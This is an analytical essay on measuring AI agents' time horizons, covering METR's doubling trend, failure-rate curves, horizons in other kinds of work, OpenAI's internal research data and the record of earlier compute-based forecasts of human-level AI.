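Other tasks are hard for reasons that more time doesn't fix. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed in 1915 to discover general relativity. If most never would have, human time is not a useful measure of the task, and a model would not get closer to the discovery by becoming more reliable at routine steps.

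### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord found that his curve, which has one adjustable number per model, fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's curve, which has two. But his curve predicts that the 80% horizon will be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. It was about 25% as long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is close, but only 9% for Opus 4.5.

Ord changed his mind after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more general formula, the Weibull curve:

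success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the scale of the horizon and k describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant when k = 1, as in Ord's first model, and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) reported that Hamilton's estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. For AI models, k had changed little over the years, while λ had grown. The lower value for people fits METR's human data, in which about half of the people succeeded at 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% at 12-hour tasks. A constant risk would predict a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, while k = 0.37 predicts 22%.

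The value of k matters most to anyone who needs reliable results. The table shows what the two curves predict for a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours.

| Success rate | Horizon if the risk is constant | Horizon if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

Both curves stretch evenly as models improve, so all the horizons in a column double together. But with k = 0.6, the risk of failure at each point in the task has to fall by only a third to double them, rather than by half. The link between task length and reliability depends on the curve. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord says it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

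A falling success curve can't show whether the risk of failure changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for a model, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of two hours. The risk is constant within each task. The model completes 55% of all four-hour tasks and 38% of all eight-hour ones. If every task had the same constant risk, the eight-hour figure would be 55% squared, or about 30%, so in the overall results the risk will seem to fall with time. This happens because the model fails the hard tasks early, and the easy ones account for most of its successes at greater lengths. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

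Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves are also compatible with a rising risk, and proposes using repeated attempts at the same task to distinguish between the explanations. A model with a 50% chance on every task will succeed twice in a row on 25% of them, while a model that always completes half of the tasks and always fails the rest will succeed twice on 50%. METR's repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome more often than they would if all tasks of a given length were equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under METR's simple model.

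After allowing for such differences between tasks, Zhao found no clear evidence that the risk falls. In the older data, the results for all five leading models suggest that the average risk rises at some point during a task. In the newer data, the same is true for nine of ten leading models, but for none when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. Zhao's method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody can verify from these data.

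Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. A model's mistakes may cause more mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues observed in models that did not reason before answering. Or tasks may become harder for AI faster than they become longer for humans. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test models on the same task at several lengths.

### Paying by the hour

The best case for taking task length literally is economic. Sinha and colleagues point out that "human labor is often compensated for its time". An employer who pays by the hour pays twice as much for a two-day task as for a one-day task, so a system that can do the longer task replaces twice as much paid work. Lewis also finds this a reasonable argument for linking the horizon to productivity, though not to intelligence.

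In Ord's half-life model, an AI with a 50% horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability 2^(−t/h). Suppose an hour of human work is worth w, an AI attempt costs almost nothing and a failed attempt is worthless. An attempt is then worth w · t · 2^(−t/h) on average. This value peaks at 0.53 · w · h, when t is about 1.44 times the horizon, so doubling the horizon doubles the value of the best single attempt. However, the AI succeeds only 37% of the time at that task length, so the calculation applies only where someone can recognise failures cheaply. Where a mistake is expensive, a buyer will care about the much shorter 99% horizon.

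Equating doubled task length with doubled capability also assumes that the work comes in one piece. Many long jobs can be split up, and a model with a horizon of one hour can do much of a 40-hour job if a person divides it, checks each piece and has the model redo the failures. A longer horizon saves that person time by reducing the number of handovers. The job takes 80 handovers in half-hour pieces and five in eight-hour pieces. Each doubling of the length that the model can handle reliably halves the number, so the first doubling saves 40 handovers and the fourth saves five. For work that divides easily, the benefit of longer tasks therefore levels off.

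Doubling is worth more when a job is hard to divide. Someone looking for a fault in a large program may not know what the pieces are until the work is nearly finished, and explaining the problem to a new worker every half hour could take longer than solving it. A model is of little use for such a job until its horizon is long enough, and then it can replace all of the paid time. The value of a doubling therefore depends on how much work of each length employers need and how easily they can divide it, neither of which the horizon measures.

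## Does the doubling appear in other kinds of work?

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are a small part of paid work. Time horizons have also grown exponentially in most other fields where researchers have estimated them, though from very different starting points and at different rates. But in some kinds of work, AI systems do almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, so task length is a poor measure of their ability. In AI companies' own research, horizons appear to be much shorter than on METR's benchmark.

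### From science questions to self-driving cars

For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Cheng applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software. Where a benchmark had only an overall score for each model, they assumed that success falls with task length as quickly as on METR's own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. Many of the human times were rough. Kwa timed himself on one set of competition mathematics problems, and for programming puzzles he used his own times from preparing for job interviews.

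| Kind of work | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer or web browser | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | – | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | – |

METR's own doubling time was then about four months, in the middle of the first group. Computer use was improving about as fast but was roughly two years behind. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. Part of the gap may come from a narrow weakness, inaccurate mouse clicks, which appeared in more than 75% of the failures sampled from one computer-use benchmark. However, agents also did badly on a benchmark that let them read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

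Kwa and Cheng counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. The horizon grew only about 1.5-fold a year, not much faster than Moore's law. The data come from Tesla owners, who may use the software only where they expect it to work well. Kwa and Cheng think Waymo's cars are probably far ahead of Tesla's.

The method did not work for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. This does not show that the model could do 17 hours of work, because a question about an hour-long film may depend on a few moments that a person could skip to. Kwa and Cheng tried counting only the parts of a video needed for the answer, and found little or no link between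 their length and a model's success.

They therefore left out any benchmark where doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models. On a set of freelance programming jobs, price could not be used in place of task length, because it had no significant relationship with the success of OpenAI's o1.

The similar doubling times are weaker evidence of a general trend than they look, because researchers don't choose benchmarks at random. Good benchmarks are easy to run and score, and therefore easy to train for, and their designers may prefer fields where they expect progress soon. METR points out that the key skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in these tests.

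### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has made its own estimates of how fast AI's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks is growing, and they have repeatedly turned out to be too slow. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the institute first put the doubling time at eight months, or growth of 2.8-fold a year. It later shortened this to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year, and the newest models then scored above both trends.

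This is useful support for METR's finding because it comes from another organisation. It is weaker evidence about other occupations, because hacking is close to the work in METR's suite, which already includes some cybersecurity tasks, and because an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of work. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and had GPT-4 select the tasks that a language model could shorten by at least 10%. They then collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 of these tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models.

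People with experience of the work estimated how long each task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, though only as minimally sufficient. The survey produced more than 60,000 ratings. About 60% of the answers scored 7 or higher, and 27% got a 9, which means the answer was better than an average worker's.

The time a task takes people hardly predicted these results. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate from 60% to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same formula to METR's data, the slope was four times as steep, so the same increase would lower 60% to 34%. Average success ranged from about 50% in legal work to 69% in installation and repair (counting only tasks that involve text). In roughly half of the 22 occupational groups, the link between task length and success was not statistically significant.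 Across all the tasks, doubling the length raised the odds of failure by only 8%. Under the rule that Kwa and Cheng used to exclude video, this effect is too small for a time horizon to be meaningful.

It is still possible to calculate one, and the result looks spectacular. The task length at which the best models succeed doubled every 2.7 months between the spring of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, faster than on METR's suite. Mertens and colleagues warn against relying on this figure, because the doubling time depends on the slope of the curve:

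doubling time = 0.30 × b / g

Here b is the drop in the log-odds of success when a task gets ten times as long, and g is the monthly gain in log-odds from newer models. With b = 0.27, a g of 0.03 gives a doubling time of 2.7 months. If b were 1.08, as in METR's data, the same g would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months. The doubling time is shorter when b is small because success then falls slowly with task length, so a small improvement in the models greatly increases the task length at which they succeed 50% of the time.

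Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the success rate. On tasks of about an hour and a half, it rose from roughly 60% to 70% in those five quarters. A g of 0.03 means that the odds of an acceptable answer grew about 1.4-fold a year. By the same formula, the odds of success on METR's tasks grew about 2.3-fold a year for models of 2024, when the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Success on the ordinary tasks therefore improved more slowly, even though the horizon on them doubled faster.

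The paper's title refers to what workers would notice. If success falls steeply with task length, AI can quickly go from failing at a job to doing it well, like a wave breaking. If success depends little on length, it rises gradually on short and long tasks alike, more like a tide. In the survey, newer models did better by about the same amount at every task length.

Mertens and colleagues think a difference in the type of work is the more likely reason their curve is so much flatter than METR's. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, while theirs often don't. They ruled out some other explanations. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones barely changed its slope. Wrong estimates of human time would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference.

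The format may matter even more. Every task had to fit into a single prompt that contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. A person who works on a report for a week spends much of that time finding information, talking to colleagues and correcting earlier mistakes, and this format leaves most of that out. The slope for computer and mathematical occupations supports this explanation. It was 0.29, nearly as flat as the average, even though METR takes its tasks from this field.

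### Research inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe their agents doing real work that takes many steps. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often coding agents independently completed tasks for the company's researchers.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate in the first row doubled, but comparing tasks of different lengths is more informative. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, the length of task that agents could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

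Fitting a logistic curve through each month's two points gives a rough estimate of the horizons. Each point is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rates. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Both horizons lie outside the range of the data, the 80% one far outside, so they show only how much the apparent pace can depend on the chosen success rate.

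In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam, an author and investor, concentrates on the 80% horizon. He puts it at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He finds that the horizons one would expect from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long for OpenAI (about nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (about six hours). He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

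The nine and six hours are extrapolations, however. The longest 80% horizon that Naam mentions from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and Claude Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using in October.

Experts also work faster than the people METR timed. METR compares its horizons to what a new hire or a remote contractor could do, not a professional who already knows the project. Naam accepts that this could make up to a tenfold difference, so that a 16-minute job for an OpenAI researcher would take two hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. The full correction may not apply, because OpenAI estimated how long "a human" would take, and that person need not be an expert on the project.

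Some requests fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken, and that affects the 80% horizon most. If 15% of requests are impossible for such reasons, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's figure for OpenAI already includes an adjustment for this, and he finds that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. Researchers who delegate work have to deal with such requests, most of which benchmarks leave out by design.

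A more serious problem for both sides is that researchers choose what to delegate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in these choices. Its agents completed 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those for launching them and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds 72% for technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. The rates differ less across broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

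With differences this large, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks and the rest is code with a 25% success rate, agents complete 30% overall. If monitoring grows to 40%, they complete 47%. Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, noted marked growth in monitoring and technical help between January and August. The success rate can also understate progress, because researchers may give better agents harder problems that take a person just as long. The amount of work has certainly changed, as Infobae reports that agents worked 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May.

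The September data had further weaknesses. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents failed in most of those, the true success rates were lower. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's figures are therefore reasonable evidence that horizons in real research also grew quickly in 2026, at least at 50% success, but they are too weak to establish an exact doubling time. Naam is right that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of the tasks that researchers can count on AI to finish. His claim that reliable performance is growing much more slowly could be important, but it depends on four months of data from one company.

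### Open-ended work and judgement

For some research tasks, no program can test whether the work is good. METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that require judgement, such as designing an evaluation or scoring arguments. The models did worse on its open-ended tasks, which agrees with METR's earlier findings on how AI companies use agents internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or looking for security flaws, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker when the work required strategic judgement.

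METR has also tried measuring open-ended research in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the human does. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed had taken about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500.

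Six models each tried to improve on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's price for human work, $3,300 buys about 21 hours, which is a respectable result, but the human cost is very uncertain. The human estimate also covers the whole contest, including early improvements that may have been easier to find than the ones left for the agents. No one can calculate a doubling time from these results, because the older models' horizons were zero.

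According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers said that people came up with all the central ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. These are recollections from a small group, but they suggest that AI began helping with ideas later than it began helping to carry them out.

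### Do programmers get more done?

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although AI systems that can complete longer tasks should help people finish work sooner. The study covered 16 programmers and 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

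The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, and the tasks took around two hours on average. But these programmers were experts on their own projects, and contractors can need 5 to 18 times as long, so a two-hour task might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. That would make the slowdown much less surprising, because the tasks would have been far beyond what the models could do alone.

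METR had trouble repeating the experiment with better models. By early 2026, it had found that its second study was missing work that the programmers expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer keeps the first half out of the study to avoid having to do those tasks by hand, the study will find no effect. Many programmers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer showed how much they got done. In February 2026, METR announced that it would redesign the study.

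## How have forecasts from doubling trends turned out?

People were forecasting machine intelligence from doubling trends long before METR timed people on software tasks. Early forecasters had only one trend, the falling price of computing. They estimated how much computation a human brain performs and calculated when an affordable machine would match it. Some predicted the hardware fairly well, but this helped them much less than they had hoped in predicting when machines would become intelligent.

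### Matching the brain's speed

One of the best-known estimates of the brain's computing power, in Moravec's (1998) *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts with the retina. Moravec estimated that the human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, instructions a second for the whole brain.

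Moravec, a roboticist, checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at about a thirtieth of that speed. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently.

Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, and by the late 1990s they seemed to be doubling every 12 months. Moravec concluded that a $1,000 machine would match the brain in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, performs about 56 trillion operations a second at standard precision and several times as many at lower precision. The card has to be installed in a computer and is fast only at arithmetic it can do in parallel, but this is close for a forecast made 27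 years earlier.

His earlier forecasts had much earlier dates. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists how they changed.

| Written | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a project costing a few billion dollars | in about 10 years |
| late 1970s | 10¹² | a supercomputer | in about 20 years |
| mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
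| late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec still thought engineers could close a million-fold gap between computers and the brain in ten years. He later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings. He also cut the budget he assumed by a factor of a few million, or about 21 doublings, after he gave up hope of an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. His forecast dates therefore moved mainly because he changed his mind about who would pay. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computing, as he had imagined in 1974.

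The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the doubling itself to speed up. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), wrote that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and some new technology to take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. He estimated the brain's capacity from its parts:

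10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach this figure by 2010, and $1,000 of computing to reach it around 2023. The first forecast was about two years early, since IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012. The second was much too early. The RTX 5080 falls short by a factor of about 360 at standard precision, and by a factor of 11 even on Nvidia's highest figure, which counts operations on very short numbers. The doubling time had stopped shrinking. Over 22 years, doubling every year would multiply performance per dollar by about four million, while doubling every 21 months, the recent pace for AI chips, would multiply it by about 6,000.

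Kurzweil thought that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift his forecast dates by only a few years. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that power at 10¹⁶ calculations a second if a machine only has to reproduce what each region does, and at about 10¹⁹ if it has to simulate every neuron in detail. The second figure is a thousand times the first, so reaching it would take about ten more doublings, or about ten years if computing power doubles every year and more than 17 if it doubles every 21 months.

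Kurzweil said that the hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, and predicted that the software would come later. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists his predictions that computers would be able to simulate an entire brain by 2025 and that machine intelligence would match people's "in range and subtlety" by 2030. The first did not happen, and the second is still open.

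### Does software keep up?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this step in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They argued that faster hardware brings human-level intelligence only if software improves just as quickly, and that such software would require a deep understanding of how minds work. They said a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get any further.

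Kurzweil replied that software also improves exponentially, citing a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This example is good evidence that algorithms can improve as fast as hardware on a task people already know how to solve, but Allen and Greaves were asking about tasks that nobody knew how to program. Developers later avoided the brake without meeting Allen's condition. They trained large networks on text and still don't fully understand how those networks work.

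Moravec believed that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the typical researcher's computer was what mattered. If so, one could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies have since done something like the first part, by concentrating computing power in a few very large training runs.

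### From running a brain to training one

The early calculations left out training. A machine running at Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 160,000 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train a human-level system. She asked readers not to share the key graphics separately from the report, because there might well be errors. The report forecasts "transformative AI", which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

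Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the six hypotheses, or "anchors", behind the estimate. One sets the training compute equal to everything a human brain computes between birth and the age of 32. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common central estimate for the brain, that is about 10²⁴ operations. Another uses all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved, which is more than 10⁴⁰. A third starts from the human genome. The other three carry most of the weight and assume a neural network comparable to the brain:

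training compute = operations per second × seconds per attempt × number of attempts

Tasks differ in how long the system must work before it can tell whether an attempt went well. An hour-long attempt takes 3,600 times as much compute as a one-second attempt. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls this the most contentious part of the analysis. Long tasks may break down into short ones, as when a model writes an essay one sentence at a time. If they don't, training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks lasting days or months would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021.

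Cotra then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets to estimate when a developer could afford the training run. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls the result as a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By then, her own median had moved to 2040.

Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has grown faster than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares her inputs with figures from Epoch AI. She had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which tripled each year. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for image recognition, then assumed slower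 progress for harder problems. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

The gap between tripling each year and gaining 30% each year compounds to a factor of about 150 over six years. Correcting such inputs in researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model moves its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten finds this encouraging, because fixing one or two numbers brings the forecast into line with current opinion. But this agreement is weak evidence for the method, because current opinion is also a forecast. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve still differ widely, and no one has yet tested the link between the brain's computation and the compute a machine needs.

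### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach. He thought the anchors had no known connection to how people would build such a system, and that new methods would change how much compute it needed. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

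Cotra had anticipated part of this, arguing in her report that the median can still be useful if AI arrives by some other route, since new ideas might bring it sooner and unforeseen obstacles might delay it. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms and values the method for the range of dates it gives.

Astral Codex Ten argues that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has happened, because progress still comes largely from compute and remains measurable. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) counts reasoning models as such a shift. Part of the disagreement is over how big a change must be to count as a new method. Either way, Yudkowsky's expectation of a date before 2050 looks better today than Cotra's median, though he made far fewer claims that could be checked.

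According to the same reply, if a forecaster multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. This works only if the forecaster knows enough to get each guess within a factor of two. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, which the reply takes as a sign that the anchor has little to do with its subject. Astral Codex Ten answers that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them hardly changes the result. That is a reason to think the extreme anchors don't distort the median, but not a reason to trust the anchors in the middle.

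The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the model mostly restated its assumption that Moore's law would continue. He was wrong about which input mattered, but right that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses.

### How far ahead can a trend be trusted?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested extrapolation on past data. They collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, fitted several formulas to the early part of each record, and compared the predictions with what came next. One formula was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production.

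Wright's law predicted best, but Moore's law was nearly as good because production usually grew exponentially too. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, and x grows as e^(gt), then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of w × g. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. AI has a similar ambiguity. A line fitted to release dates implies that doublings will continue on schedule, but if compute and research effort drive the trend, it would slow down if their growth slowed.

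Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, used records of 53 technologies to work out how quickly forecasts go wrong. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. In its simplest form, the model gives

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m the number of years of past data and K the size of a typical yearly surprise. The first term under the root comes from new surprises. The second comes from getting the trend's slope slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead one looks.

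For a one-year forecast, the error is 1.08 K with six years of data and only slightly more, 1.22 K, with two. For a five-year forecast, the errors are 3.0 K and 4.2 K. By this reasoning, METR's trend since 2024 can support a forecast for next year but is a poor basis for one about 2031. The trend since 2019 covers more years, but the formula assumes that the underlying rate never changed, and METR's rate probably did. Both data sets also make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because technologies that stall early seldom leave long price records.

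### Forecasts made from AI trends

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR extended their trend and forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that the trend might not hold for real work. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, correcting the error would delay the forecast by less than two years, assuming a doubling time of 207 days.

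So far the forecast looks too slow. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. At one doubling every 207 days, that would have grown to about ten hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The reported time horizon for recent models, including Astra, is about a working week.

The AI 2027 scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the other direction by predicting progress that was too fast. In one version of the model behind it, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, which is a singularity in Felten's literal sense. According to Naam, the scenario had AI completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027. When the team graded its predictions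 for 2025, it found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Naam calculates that, for research inside AI companies, the scenario overstates task lengths more than a hundredfold, though the team had warned that real work might lag behind benchmarks.

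The two forecasts used roughly the same data but missed in opposite directions within 20 months. They differed mainly in whether they assumed the doubling time would stay constant or keep shrinking.

Forecasters who relied less on trends have mostly been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts expected a system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments, expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) still puts the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the top tenth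 of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress, but the forecasters' error about mathematics contests doesn't prove that they are wrong about whole occupations.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, finds that most methods now give earlier dates for artificial general intelligence than they did. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour in the same survey was 2116. Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

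### From a week to a month to a year

The time until a horizon reaches some target is

months = doubling time × log₂(target / starting horizon)

A starting value of 40 hours matches the reported working week and is at the top of the 30-to-40-hour estimate that Naam cites from Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The table also gives 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's previous task suite could measure reliably, and roughly 2 hours 13 minutes, calculated from OpenAI's in-house data.

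| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | one month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| 40 hours | one year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20.3 | 39.5 |
| 16 hours | one month | 3.4 | 12.2 | 23.7 |
| 16 hours | one year | 7.0 | 25.1 | 48.8 |
| 2 hours 13 minutes | one month | 6.2 | 22.4 | 43.6 |
| 2 hours 13 minutes | one year | 9.8 | 35.3 | 68.7 |

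If AI systems can complete 40-hour tasks with 50% success in November 2026, doubling trends would have them completing one-month tasks at the same success rate in the summer of 2027 or early 2028, and one-year tasks in the summer of 2028 or early 2030.

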